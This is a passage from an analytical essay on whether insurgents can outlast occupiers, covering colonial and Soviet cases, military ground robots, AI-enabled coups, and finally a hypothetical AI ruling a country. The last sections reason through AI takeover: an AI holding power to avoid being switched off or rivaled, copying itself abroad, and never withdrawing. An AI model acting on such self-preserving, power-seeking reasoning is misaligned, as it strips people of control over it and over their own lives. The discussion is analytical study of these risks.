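Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956 and ended a programme of liberal reform in Czechoslovakia in 1968. Mack thought the Soviet stake was unusually high in both cases. Czechoslovakia processed Soviet raw materials in its factories and formed a corridor from western Europe to the Soviet border. Invaders from the west had already attacked Russia or the Soviet Union twice that century. Mack argued that Moscow's greatest fear was that the demand for national independence would spread to the other satellites and finally to the Soviet Union itself.

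Neither case shows that an occupier with a high stake can withstand political attrition, because attrition never began. The main fighting in Hungary lasted about a week, and the Czechoslovak leaders told their army not to resist. Soviet troops were still in both countries in 1989, but Gorbachev didn't use them to stop the communist governments of Eastern Europe from falling. He valued the region less than his predecessors had; insurgents had not worn him down.

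Settlers raise the stakes in a different way. Mack observed that French settlers in Algeria and Portuguese settlers in Africa were intensely loyal to the home country until it seemed about to desert them, and were then likely to try to break away, as white Rhodesians did successfully in 1965. He argued that a successful break turns the war into something like a civil war, which is total for both sides because the settlers would lose their position as a ruling group if defeated. He expected settlers to be harder to beat in many ways than the far stronger state that had abandoned them, because almost nothing would restrain their use of force.

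### Britain in the South African War

Britain had come to believe that its empire depended on defeating the two Boer republics. In March 1900 its troops captured Bloemfontein, the first Boer capital to fall. The surviving Boer commanders met to decide whether to surrender, but were closely divided. Guerrilla war would mean leaving their families in British hands, and according to Arreguín-Toft, it was their faith in British civility that led them to choose it.

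The British burned about 30,000 farmhouses, strung barbed wire between thousands of small forts, and put Boer women and children into camps. *The Boer War* describes Lord Kitchener's aim as separating the commandos, the mounted Boer units, from their supplies. As many as 28,000 Boer women and children died in the camps, mostly of disease. The British had not intended these deaths, which outnumbered both armies' battle deaths. At least 14,000 Africans died in separate camps.

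The last Boer commandos surrendered in May 1902. Over two and a half years, Britain had used about 450,000 men against fewer than 90,000 Boers and spent more than £200 million. About 22,000 of its men had died, mostly of disease. After an outcry at home over the concentration camps, the government improved them but continued the war.

Downes (2007), in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*, uses this war to challenge the common belief that indiscriminate violence against civilians drives them to the guerrillas. The Wilson Quarterly's *Victims of War*, a review of his later book, reports his view that desperation leads even democracies to target civilians and that regime type is not significant. This weakens Merom's argument, since Britain had an elected parliament, a free press and an educated middle class that knew about the camps.

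Britain ruled the defeated Boers only briefly. The peace terms promised them self-government, and by 1907 Boer-led parties governed both former republics. Louis Botha, who had commanded the Transvaal's army, became the first prime minister of a united South Africa in 1910 and kept it loyal to the empire in the First World War. Britain had secured the sea route it fought for, and it kept the expense of staying low by returning most of the government to the Boers. The terms also put off the question of votes for Africans until after self-government, so power went to the settlers, most of them Boers.

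### The Soviet Union in Ukraine and the Baltic states

The Ukrainian Insurgent Army (UPA) fought for an independent Ukraine against the Germans and then the Soviet Union. *Examining the Authoritarian Model of Counter-insurgency* (Zhukov, 2007) cites German intelligence estimates of 80,000 to 100,000 fighters in May 1944. By that autumn the UPA moved freely over about a quarter of Ukraine, an area of 160,000 square kilometres with more than ten million people. It could hide in mountains, marshes and dense forest, and its shadow government collected taxes.

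The UPA had little outside help, though. Ukrainian emigrants publicised the cause, but the foreign supplies that arrived were irregular and insufficient. Once the Red Army had occupied eastern Europe and was working with Polish and Czechoslovak border troops, the UPA had few places to retreat to.

Moscow intended to absorb western Ukraine permanently, with collective farms and one-party rule. Its forces resettled more than 266,000 people, and almost 130,000 died, according to *Population Resettlement in War* (Zhukov, 2015). For 1944 to 1946, Soviet police claimed about seven dead on the insurgent side for every soldier, policeman or civilian the UPA killed. The insurgents nonetheless resisted the occupying regimes for about fourteen years, according to *The Insurgent Movement in Ukraine During 1940s-1950s*, though organised fighting had largely ended by the early 1950s.

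The Soviet campaign in the Baltic states was similar. Partisans known as the Forest Brothers were strongest in Lithuania, where about 20,000 of them died. In March 1949 the Soviet authorities deported more than 90,000 people from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania within a few days, most of them women, children and old people. Peasants who had seen their neighbours sent to Siberia joined the collective farms in large numbers, and the partisans lost the private farms that had fed them. Organised resistance had ended by about 1953.

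Zhukov thinks a dictatorship had real advantages in this kind of war, such as a large secret police and no pressure to use minimum force. But he found that this freedom encouraged excesses that often threatened the whole campaign. Soviet forces tortured, raped and executed people, which increased sympathy for the UPA. The UPA sometimes exploited this by raiding villages in Red Army uniforms. Moscow had few ways of learning that its methods were backfiring. The UPA also made serious mistakes. It conscripted men by threatening their families, executed informers along with their close relatives, and took part in a campaign that killed up to 40,000 Poles by Zhukov's figure, though other estimates are higher. The Soviet victory is therefore not clear evidence that terror was the best method.

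### When violence against civilians works

Russia has faced about two dozen insurgencies and large revolts since 1917, and Zhukov (2012) describes its response as the opposite of the British "hearts and minds" approach. Zhukov (2015) found forced resettlement in 90 of 307 counterinsurgency campaigns since 1816, and democracies accounted for about half of those 90, with autocracies making up the rest. The United States used it in more conflicts (13) than Russia and the Soviet Union (11).

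Zhukov explains resettlement with a model in which civilians want above all to be safe. They can join the government, join the rebels or stay neutral. Each side punishes its opponent's supporters but sometimes hits the wrong people. The rebels live among the population, so they make fewer mistakes. Let ρ be the amount of punishment a side inflicts and θ the share that hits its intended targets. The government can win by punishment alone only if

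ρ(government) × θ(government) > ρ(rebels) × θ(rebels)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rebels carry out 100 attacks and hit the right person 80 per cent of the time, while the government does so only 20 per cent of the time. The government then needs 400 attacks to match the rebels' 80 accurate ones, and the other 320 hit bystanders. If it manages only 200, it hits 40 rebels and 160 bystanders. Joining the rebels is then safer than joining the government, and staying neutral is the most dangerous choice, so a moderately brutal government drives people to join the rebels.

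Resettlement avoids this problem because it removes the people who might help the rebels. It also deprives the government of local support, but a large state can bring in soldiers and money from elsewhere. Zhukov tested the model on records of 17,171 rebel attacks and Soviet operations in Ukraine between 1943 and 1955. He found that Soviet authorities resettled people where they had trouble telling rebels from civilians, and that rebel activity in those places then fell substantially. The pattern fits the model well, although the records come from the secret police, who had reasons to make their work look successful.

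*Mass Killings of Civilians in Counter-Insurgency* (Plakoudas 2015) describes a narrower account by Downes, in which mass violence can defeat an insurgency only if the population and area are both small, the insurgents are cut off from foreign allies, and local people are firmly committed to the insurgents. But western Ukraine had neither a small population nor a small area, and the Boer republics together covered more ground than Germany does today. The condition about foreign allies fits both cases much better. The British and the Soviets also had enough troops to divide up a large territory, which may be why its size mattered less.

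Plakoudas gives examples of mass violence both succeeding and failing. Between 1928 and 1932 Italy deported more than half the nomadic population of Cyrenaica, in eastern Libya, to camps where 40 per cent of them died within three years, and the revolt collapsed. In 1876 Ottoman troops crushed a Bulgarian rising within two months, but their massacres outraged Europe and gave Russia a reason to declare war. The Ottoman Empire lost that war and had to accept a self-governing Bulgaria. Plakoudas also cites a RAND study of 30 insurgencies, which found that mass violence tends to succeed militarily in the short run but do harm later. MacDonald, in *Civilized Barbarism*, draws on 193 colonial wars to argue that colonial powers have their own incentives to harm civilians, so lessons from other wars may not apply to them.

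Winning such a campaign does not ensure that the ruler stays. Britain resettled about a million Kikuyu in Kenya and defeated the Mau Mau rebels among them by 1960, but Kenya became independent in 1963. Fear also fades when the ruler can no longer punish people. In *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty*, Rozenas and Zhukov (2019) found that the Ukrainian communities that suffered most in Stalin's famine of 1932 to 1934 were more loyal to Moscow than others while it could punish them, and more hostile when it could not. When Ukraine voted on independence in December 1991, more than 95 per cent of voters in the old UPA strongholds supported it. By then, though, Moscow had held the region for almost half a century after the war, and most of the people who had fought it were dead.

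### Chechnya, lost and retaken

Russia fought two wars over Chechnya, a republic in the Caucasus that declared independence in 1991. In December 1994 Russian troops invaded to install a friendly government. Their New Year's Eve assault on the capital, Grozny, was a disaster. Cassidy puts Russia's losses at close to 6,000 dead in under two years. The war was unpopular, journalists reported it freely, and President Boris Yeltsin faced an election in the summer of 1996. That August the Chechens recaptured Grozny, and Russia agreed to withdraw.

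Chechnya was inside Russia's borders, so Moscow could hardly have called it a distant interest. But a legal claim to the territory did not by itself give Russians much to fight for, and Russia gave up a war against about a million people, mostly for the reasons Mack would expect.

In August 1999 militants from Chechnya invaded neighbouring Dagestan, and in September bombs in apartment buildings killed about 300 people in Russian cities. The authorities blamed Chechens, though some critics suspect the Russian security services. Support for a new war rose sharply, as did the popularity of the new prime minister, Vladimir Putin. Russian forces destroyed much of Grozny and took it in early 2000. Moscow then handed much of the fighting to Chechens under Akhmad Kadyrov, a former separatist, and later under his son Ramzan. It declared its operation over in April 2009, after nearly ten years. Russia's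 losses were again about 6,000 by the official count, though other estimates are higher. Many thousands of civilians also died.

The second war is good evidence that resolve matters, because the territory and the opponent were the same and Russians were now much more willing to fight. But Russia also changed its methods. The Kadyrovs' men knew who the insurgents were, which reduced the information problem in Zhukov's model. Putin also brought the main television channels under control, so the losses had less effect on public opinion. Lyall compared Chechen villages shelled by Russian artillery with similar villages that were not shelled, and found that later insurgent attacks fell by about a quarter in the shelled villages relative to the others. He studied a heavily garrisoned area where the insurgents were already weakening, so the finding may not apply to the start of a war. To keep Chechnya,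 Moscow still has to fund most of its budget and let Ramzan Kadyrov rule much as he likes.

### Does conquest pay?

A ruler who profits from a territory can stay even if resistance never ends, because in the stay condition b alone exceeds c. In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) argues that ruthless invaders can still profit from modern countries by repressing opposition and compelling an industrial society to work for them. His cases include the German occupations of the two world wars, the French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He disagrees with the many scholars who think a nationalist population will strike, sabotage and rebel until the occupier loses money.

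A rich country has more for an occupier to take. From 1940 Germany charged France 20 million marks a day for the cost of its own occupation. People in a rich country also depend on wages, rations and electricity, which an occupier can cut off, so they find it hard to refuse to cooperate. But Liberman thinks Germany gained little from Belgium in the First World War, and France little from the first phase of the Ruhr occupation, because neither was ruthless enough.

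Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, objects that Liberman studied only countries that an invader had conquered securely enough to exploit. A population that fiercely resists invasion would probably fiercely resist occupation too, so the sample leaves out the hardest cases, such as Vietnam, Afghanistan and Britain in 1940. Brooks also doubts that the Soviet empire was profitable, citing an estimate that it cost as much as 3 per cent of Soviet national product in 1980, with 64 per cent of that going to Eastern Europe. In 1988 the Soviet premier was shocked to read that subsidies to the East European allies came to $17 billion a year.

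Liberman replies that the allies spent more than that on their own armies, which served Soviet defence. Brooks doubts that those armies would have been loyal in a war, and he is probably right that they were not worth the money. He adds that advanced economies now offer a conqueror less, because firms spread production across many countries and depend more on knowledge. A conqueror who captures a factory may find that its suppliers, partners and best engineers are abroad.

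Liberman also excludes the cost of conquering a territory and any punishment by other countries. This is reasonable for measuring what an occupier can extract, but these factors determined what happened to several of the empires he studies. Germany was still extracting a great deal from western Europe in 1944, when Allied armies drove it out. In *Vassals can be good for you*, Danchev asks whether conquest pays in Chechnya or Gaza, where the profits seem small at best. Russia's determination in Chechnya had more to do with keeping the country together, which counts towards the value of ending resistance, v in the stay condition.

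### Russian rule in occupied Ukraine

Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and backed separatist governments in part of eastern Ukraine. After its full-scale invasion in 2022, it declared four more regions part of Russia, although it did not fully control any of them. By late 2025 it held about a fifth of Ukraine. A 2020 amendment to the Russian constitution forbids giving up Russian territory, which makes any withdrawal more embarrassing.

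The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Resettlement Strategy in Occupied Ukraine* (2026) describes a systematic campaign to repopulate the occupied areas with Russian citizens. Officials use property law to seize homes they class as ownerless, many of which belong to people who fled. The institute, an American research group, said in May 2026 that the campaign had accelerated over the previous year.

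Stalin's police mainly moved suspected opponents out of western Ukraine. Moscow is now moving Russians into occupied territory, which also gives each family that settles there a reason to oppose withdrawal. If Mack is right about settlers, this increases Moscow's future stake and will make it harder for a later Russian leader to decide, as Gorbachev did in Eastern Europe, that the territory is not worth keeping.

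The war in Ukraine does not yet show whether an occupied people can outlast such a ruler, because Ukraine's regular army, with foreign weapons, does most of the fighting. Partisans have killed officials and reported targets but have not forced Russia out of any city by themselves. The army has forced Russia to give up territory it had declared annexed. Russia annexed the Kherson region in September 2022 and abandoned the regional capital six weeks later, after Ukrainian attacks on the bridges had made its troops there too hard to supply.

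### Portugal: the officers refuse

Mack thought Portugal, the oldest and weakest of the imperial powers, had held on to its colonies the longest partly because of the settlers and partly because of money. When Britain and France left Africa, their companies kept their investments and their governments stopped paying for administration. Portugal was too poor to do the same. Foreign capital increasingly dominated the main businesses in its colonies, so Portugal profited from the colonies only while it governed them. Angola also had oil and large mineral reserves not yet fully exploited.

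Portugal's colonial wars began in Angola in 1961 and spread to Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique. About 8,300 Portuguese soldiers died over thirteen years. As a share of the population, that was roughly three times what the United States lost in Vietnam from all causes. Military spending reached about 40 per cent of the government's budget, and conscripts could serve for four years. As Mack pointed out, Portugal also depended for arms on its NATO allies, some of which objected to the wars.

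On 25 April 1974 a group of mostly junior officers overthrew the Portuguese government. Many had served several tours in Africa and saw no prospect of victory, although their first complaint was about a decree on promotions. Marcelo Caetano, the prime minister, had never agreed to give up the colonies, but his regime no longer had an army that would carry out its orders. He surrendered in a barracks surrounded by rebel soldiers.

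Mack had thought the settlers might now declare independence on their own, as settlers in Rhodesia had. Some in Mozambique briefly considered it, but so many whites left that it never happened. About half a million people moved from the colonies to Portugal within two years. They had somewhere else to live, so they had less at stake than it had seemed.

### Rhodesia: the neighbours change sides

White Rhodesians were about 4 per cent of the country's population when they declared independence from Britain in 1965 to avoid majority rule. The United Nations imposed comprehensive sanctions in 1968, but the economy kept growing into the mid-1970s because South Africa and Portuguese Mozambique still traded with Rhodesia. The early guerrilla attacks were easy to defeat.

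The coup in Lisbon ruined this position. Mozambique became independent in 1975, and guerrillas could now cross its border with Rhodesia, which was more than 1,200 kilometres long. South Africa, Rhodesia's one remaining ally, wanted better relations with other African states and held up supplies to force Rhodesia to negotiate. In September 1976 Ian Smith, the Rhodesian prime minister, met Henry Kissinger, by then the American secretary of state, and accepted majority rule in principle.

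The war went on for three more years while Smith looked for a version of majority rule that would keep whites in control of the army and civil service. He was running out of men, and the government called up whites in their fifties. From 1976, more whites left the country each year than arrived, and black Rhodesians made up most of the army and police. In December 1979 all sides signed an agreement in London, and Robert Mugabe, a guerrilla leader, won the election of February 1980.

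Mack was right that the settlers would fight hard. Rhodesia lasted over fourteen years, and its soldiers won most of their battles. But he treated the settlers as a group that could only rule or perish, when individual families could also emigrate, or stay and keep their farms under a black government. The London agreement made staying easier by reserving 20 of the 100 seats in parliament for whites and protecting private property for ten years.

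### South Africa: a ruler that could have fought on

Afrikaners, mostly descended from the Boers, dominated the National Party, which won the 1948 election and introduced apartheid, a system of white rule and racial separation. Securing Europe, a research project on security in the nineteenth century, traces this victory partly to bitterness over British methods in the South African War. The party stayed in power until 1994. Its government had the strongest army in the region and, by the end of the 1980s, six nuclear bombs. The armed wing of the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, never held any territory.

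Apartheid depended on the labour of the people it excluded. Black workers staffed the mines, factories and white households, and growing industries needed more of them, with better skills and closer to the cities. The government legalised black trade unions after large strikes in the 1970s, and in 1987 about 300,000 miners stopped work for three weeks. The British had driven guerrillas' families off the land, but South Africa could not deport its workforce without shutting down its economy. The white share of the population also fell, from about 19 per cent in 1960 to about 13 per cent in 1990.

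From 1984, revolts in the black townships made much of South Africa hard to govern. Foreign banks refused to renew their loans in 1985, and in 1986 the US Congress imposed sanctions over President Reagan's veto. Economists disagree about how much the sanctions cost, since apartheid already wasted money on duplicate institutions and kept most of the population poorly educated. The loss of foreign lending probably hurt more than the trade bans.

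White leaders then began to disagree about what they needed to protect. Businessmen flew to Zambia to meet the ANC in 1985, and officials held secret talks with its imprisoned leader, Nelson Mandela. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, released him and legalised the ANC in February 1990. The collapse of communism in Eastern Europe had made majority rule look less dangerous to whites. In a March 1992 referendum, 69 per cent of white voters supported the negotiations. Mandela became president after the April 1994 election.

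| | Portuguese Africa | Rhodesia | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed resistance | 1961–74 | 1966–79 | 1961–90 |
| White share of population at the end | About 4% | About 4% | About 13% |
| Main shortage | Officers willing to fight | White soldiers and an ally | Foreign loans and obedient workers |
| Who conceded | New rulers after a coup | The prime minister who had declared independence | A new president from the same party |

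Mack had grouped Israel with Rhodesia and South Africa, and Israel has survived. Jews are a majority within its pre-1967 borders, so it does not depend on people who reject it for most of its soldiers and workers.

### How far resolve protects a ruler

Rhodesia before and after 1975 is the closest case here to a controlled test. The same prime minister led the same settlers, who were about as determined in 1976 as they had been ten years earlier. Once Mozambique became independent and South Africa wanted a settlement, their determination kept Rhodesia going for only a few more years. In the stay condition, a higher stake raises v, so a ruler will continue with a smaller chance of success, but it does not provide the soldiers, loans or border controls needed to carry on.

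Britain, the Soviet Union and, in 1999, Russia had those means and faced opponents with little foreign help. Resolve seems to have been necessary for their victories, since Russia had far more troops than the Chechens in 1996 and still left. But resolve was never sufficient, and it could change. Caetano's officers stopped sharing his resolve, and de Klerk decided that whites could be safe without ruling. Even the most determined of these rulers had to keep persuading or paying others to enforce their orders, and those people could refuse, leave or change their minds.

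## Machines in place of soldiers: what happens to a human occupier's costs

Portugal lost its colonies when its officers stopped obeying, and Rhodesia ran short of white men to call up. An occupier whose machines did most of the fighting would be less exposed to either problem. In Mack's account, political attrition works through dead soldiers, conscription, money, moral criticism at home and troops who will no longer fight. Automation reduces some of these pressures much more than others, and people still decide whether to continue the occupation.

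### Robots at the front in Ukraine

The largest test so far is in Ukraine, an invaded country that is automating because it has fewer men than Russia. Its ground robots are mostly small wheeled or tracked vehicles that soldiers steer remotely. They completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). Units earn points towards new equipment for each successful mission they log, so they have a reason to overcount. Most of the missions carry supplies. Farr (2026), in *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second*, puts logistics and evacuation of the wounded at about 95% of robot tasks in the units that use robots most.

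These robots save lives by making trips near the front that aerial drones have made extremely dangerous for soldiers. They do much less to reduce the number of soldiers an army needs. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that each robot still needs an operator, but the operator survives if the enemy destroys the robot. An occupier using today's machines could therefore expect far fewer deaths but only a slightly smaller draft.

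Ukrainian Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi argues that units using robots could need up to 30 per cent fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80 per cent fewer, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*. Ukrainian officers say that one robot with a machine gun held a position for 45 days, with maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, according to Kirichenko's *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (2026). Attacking seems to be harder. Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (November 2026) describes an assault that Russian drones defeated, though the account comes from Russian sources.

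In *'Robots don't bleed'* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026), Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at a British think tank, says that ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory, much like tanks without infantry. This is a serious limitation for an occupier, whose work is mostly holding territory among civilians.

### Does the public accept war more readily?

Critics of drones fear that governments will fight more and longer wars if voters have no dead soldiers to mourn. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, tested part of this claim on 1,000 adults representative of the American population and another 1,202 recruited online. Everyone read a mock news story about an American plan to attack al-Qaeda camps in Yemen, then rated the plan on a seven-point scale. The researchers randomly varied whether the attack would use drones, crewed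 aircraft or paratroopers.

In the representative sample, the odds of a reader giving the plan the highest rating were 28 per cent lower when it used paratroopers instead of drones. If 40 per cent gave the drone plan that rating, for example, about 32 per cent would give it to the paratrooper plan. The gap was somewhat larger in the online sample. Readers rated drones no higher than crewed aircraft, perhaps because Americans are used to their pilots coming home. They expected more American casualties from a ground attack, but they did not think drones were more likely to succeed or to spare civilians.

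Walsh and Schulzke also tested whether drones make people careless about going to war. In this experiment, American forces planned to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge, and half the readers learned of good alternatives, such as dropping weapons to the Iraqis. Knowing about the alternatives made these readers 10 to 20 per cent less likely to support the attack, whether it involved drones, aircraft or ground troops, which suggests that drones did not make them careless.

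Even the modest advantage in public support that drones have over troops may be an artefact. People may assume that a government uses drones and soldiers in different kinds of conflict, so those who read about drones may have imagined a different war from those who read about soldiers. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, ran three experiments in which the weather determined the choice of weapon, and support for the attack was the same for drones and ground troops.

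These studies are reassuring about how wars start, but they offer little evidence about political attrition because they covered attacks that had not yet begun. Mueller's rule linking casualties to public support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam suggests a larger effect in a long war. Under that rule, machines that prevented nine in ten casualties would keep support about 15 percentage points higher. If Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler are right that people mainly want to see success, the gain would be smaller, because a war without casualties can still fail to make progress.

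Volunteers fought the American war in Afghanistan, few of them died each year, and the public tolerated the war for a long time. That is probably better evidence than any survey of hypothetical attacks.

### Moral criticism

Automation could also create a new objection, that machines should not decide whom to kill. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Germany, to rate the appropriateness of six military uses of AI from 1 to 7. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was rated least appropriate in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89.

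People who objected on principle to machines making life-and-death decisions were less willing to accept that system, but not noticeably less accepting of military AI in general. The question described a defensive system on a battlefield, and people might be less tolerant of armed robots policing a town.

Mack thought that a weak enemy attracts sympathy as the underdog. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that in an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, support for autonomous weapons did not depend significantly on whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. This does not refute Mack, since few people sympathise with a group that a researcher has called terrorist.

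Critics will also judge an occupier by how many civilians die. Drones can watch a target for hours before firing, which should reduce mistakes, but an army that finds targets faster may also attack more of them. Jungherr and colleagues cite reports that AI helped the United States select an unprecedented number of targets in Iran in 2026, and that civilian deaths there renewed concern about selecting targets this way. Even an accurate weapon can cause resentment among the occupied. Walsh and Schulzke cite an argument by David Kilcullen, a former adviser to the American command in Iraq, and Andrew Exum that drone strikes create a siege mentality and make people less willing to cooperate.

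### Money, and the weaker side's drones

Robots cost money, and people have to charge, repair and replace them. A Ukrainian robot manufacturer quoted in CEPA's *Ukraine’s Drone War Comes Down to Earth* estimated that replacing most frontline soldiers would take 150,000 to 200,000 ground robots a year. The manufacturer has an interest in a high figure, but Ukraine's own target for 2026 was at least 50,000. Jamming and signal delays also force units to buy better communications, and deploying the robots takes a lot of labour, according to the Lowy Institute's *Drone wall, robot shield*.

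Cheap weapons can make replacing soldiers with machines more expensive. Between January and April 2026, Ukraine spent about $330 million on more than 181,000 drones, ground robots and jamming systems, or roughly $1,800 each, according to Newsit's *Ουκρανία* (2026). *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports a Ukrainian claim that the loss of these robots forced Russia to put soldiers and armoured vehicles back on supply runs. The figure of over 4,000 is doubtful, because the Ukrainian General Staff's separate count for the whole war since 2022 was only 3,213. If the effect is real, insurgents who destroy robots fast enough can make an occupier risk its soldiers again.

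Long-range drones also weaken Mack's assumption that the occupier's homeland is safe. Ukraine's drones and missiles have knocked out more than a third of Russia's oil refining capacity, according to the Washington Monthly (2026). Ukraine is a state with an arms industry and foreign backers, so guerrillas may not be able to do the same. Such attacks can also backfire by convincing the occupier's public that it has much at stake, as the apartment bombings of 1999 did in Russia. In the stay condition, the attacks raise both the yearly cost and the value of ending resistance, but for an occupier with almost no hope of winning, mainly the extra cost would matter.

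### A cheaper occupation

Suppose that an occupier's yearly cost of 12 consists of 8 for deaths and conscription and 4 for everything else. Machines cut the 8 to 1 but raise the 4 to 6, so the total falls to 7. With victory worth 60, these are the values of k, the yearly chance of ending resistance, below which the occupier would leave:

| Yearly benefit of holding the territory | Soldiers (cost 12) | Machines (cost 7) |
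|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 12% |
| 5 | 12% | 3% |

If the occupier used machines and gained a yearly benefit of 5, it would continue a war it expected to last another twenty-five years, which means a 4 per cent chance of winning each year. If its yearly cost fell below 5, it would stay even with no chance of winning. The American occupation of Haiti lasted so long under roughly these conditions.

Low casualties do not keep an occupier in a country where it expects to gain nothing. Biden withdrew US troops from Afghanistan even though the small force there was no longer losing anyone in combat. Cheap machines might also tempt governments into occupations that matter less to them and that they would abandon more easily.

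### Watching an occupied population

Better surveillance could raise k by helping an occupier find insurgents. Suppose cameras, phone records and face recognition raised the government's accuracy from 20 to 60 per cent in the earlier example of Zhukov's model. The government would then need about 133 attacks instead of 400 to match the rebels, and about 53 would hit bystanders instead of 320. Joining the rebels would be much more dangerous than staying neutral.

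Gaza shows how such a system can fail. Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers in 2005, then watched the territory largely from outside, with cameras, sensors and remotely operated machine guns along the border. Lawyers disagree about whether Gaza was still under occupation. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on the observation towers. Its fighters and their allies broke through the barrier and killed about 1,200 people. Israeli intelligence had obtained a version of the plan more than a year earlier, but officers thought Hamas could not carry it out. Israel then sent its army back into Gaza, which cost far more than guarding the border.

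Surveillance also does not make people comply. It can help an occupier enforce a curfew, because breaking one is easy to see and punish. It helps less when the occupier needs teachers to teach its curriculum or local soldiers to risk their lives for a client government, the kinds of aims Sullivan found hardest to achieve by force. An occupier that replaces patrols with sensors may also lose the informers who explain a district's quarrels. A soldier watching a screen from another country is even further from local people than the vehicle crews Lyall and Wilson studied.

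### Armies that cannot refuse

An occupier that uses today's robots still depends on the people who operate, supply and command them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that more advanced AI could end this dependence. They point out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. This spreads power through society, and such refusals have often blocked illegal or cruel orders. An AI workforce could be loyal to one person. Strikes and civil disobedience would then become much less effective, and the ruler could eventually replace even close supporters.

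The argument is about seizing power at home, but it also applies to an occupation. With an army of loyal machines, Caetano would not have needed the officers who overthrew him, and Rhodesia would not have run out of white soldiers. South Africa could have kept its mines open during a strike if machines had also done the miners' work. An occupier with such an army would not need a client army whose men desert or exist only on the payroll.

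Machines that obeyed only the ruler would also make it easier for him to end an occupation. Such machines would not have joined the French generals' rebellion against de Gaulle over Algeria. Automation takes power away from everyone in the ranks, including those who want to fight on, so the decision whether to leave depends more on the ruler and on anyone who can still remove him, such as voters.

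The argument requires much better AI than anyone has now. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar assume systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons design, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which mass production could reduce to less than $1. At those rates, 100,000 robots working around the clock would cost about $16 billion a year now, or under $1 billion later. The fighting in Afghanistan cost the United States about $38 billion a year. The comparison understates what the robots would cost, because it leaves out their weapons, transport and combat losses. Robots also cannot yet do a soldier's job.

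Such an army might not obey its ruler either. Developers could train it to refuse illegal orders, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend, or secretly make it loyal to themselves. An enemy might hack it. Until machines can maintain and replace themselves, the ruler will still need engineers, power stations and chip factories, some of them probably abroad. A foreign supplier of chips or spare parts could pressure an automated occupier the way South Africa pressured Rhodesia.

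## Could an AI ruler with a fixed interest in control be outlasted?

A human ruler with an army of loyal machines can still change his mind, lose an election or die. Suppose instead that an AI rules a country with no human above it, though no AI today is close to ruling anyone. Many of the people resist, but the AI's interest in controlling them never fades, however long they continue.

Several of the longest conflicts ended because the rulers became less determined to stay, which an AI ruler with a fixed interest in control would not do. The Baltic states, for example, became independent in 1991, almost forty years after the Forest Brothers had lost their war. By then, Soviet leaders were no longer willing to do what Stalin had done to keep them.

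People outlast a ruler if it gives up while it still has the means to go on. They defeat it if they take those means away, for instance by cutting off its electricity. They bargain with it if it accepts a deal that suits it better than continued fighting, such as self-government for one region. An AI that nobody could outlast might still be defeated, and even if nobody could defeat it, it might still agree to a bargain.

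### The case that it never leaves

An AI could differ from the human occupiers on every term of the stay condition, b + kv > c.

The benefit, b, was small for most of the occupiers who left, because they wanted a friendly government more than the land. An AI might have wider uses for a country. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) sets out the standard argument, called instrumental convergence, that more power, autonomy and resources would help an AI pursue any goal. Power stations and chip factories would be as useful to an AI that wanted to prove theorems as to one that wanted to plant forests. Ruling would also let the AI stop people from switching it off or building a rival.

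Like the settler regimes, the AI may also have no home to retreat to. American soldiers could fly back from Saigon, but an AI whose computers are all in the country it rules might not survive a withdrawal. Each year of rule would then give it another year of existence, which b should include. This argument is weaker if the AI can copy itself to computers abroad. Software is easier to move than a farm, and even Rhodesia's settlers turned out to have more ways out than Mack expected.

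The cost, c, would lose its political part, because an AI has no voters and no bereaved families. If insurgents blew up one of its robots, it would lose the robot but would not face the domestic opposition that Mack described. If it also needed no human workers, labor strikes would do it little harm.

The AI might also have a higher k, the yearly chance of ending resistance. It could watch people more closely than any police force has. Iraqi informers expected the Americans to go home. Informers would not expect the AI to leave, so they might give it more help.

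The AI does not need a high k to stay, though. Suppose that holding the territory is worth 2 a year and costs 1. If the AI can never end the resistance, k is zero and the condition becomes 2 + 0 > 1, which still holds. The AI gains 1 every year that it stays, so how long the insurgents survive does not affect its decision. Kissinger's maxim that guerrillas win if they do not lose fails here. To make the AI leave, they would have to raise its yearly costs above 2, reduce its yearly benefit below 1, or change both enough that the costs exceed the benefit.

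Patience can keep a ruler in place even when the resistance costs more than the territory brings in. Suppose the cost is 5 a year during the fighting and would fall to 1 afterwards, with b still at 2. The ruler loses 3 a year now but would gain 1 a year in peace. A government that looks ten years ahead values victory at about 10, so it stays only if its yearly chance of winning is above 30 per cent. An AI that looks a thousand years ahead values victory at about 1,000, so it stays if that chance is above 0.3 per cent.

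### The case that it might

A fixed interest in control is not the same as a willingness to pay any price. The AI in the first example would leave if its costs rose from 1 to 3 with no prospect of victory, so it is not a committed player. If it wants control as a means to something else, each place is worth holding only for what it contributes. These invented figures assume that the AI has no chance of ending resistance anywhere:

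| Territory | Yearly benefit | Yearly cost | Does the AI stay? |
|---|---|---|---|
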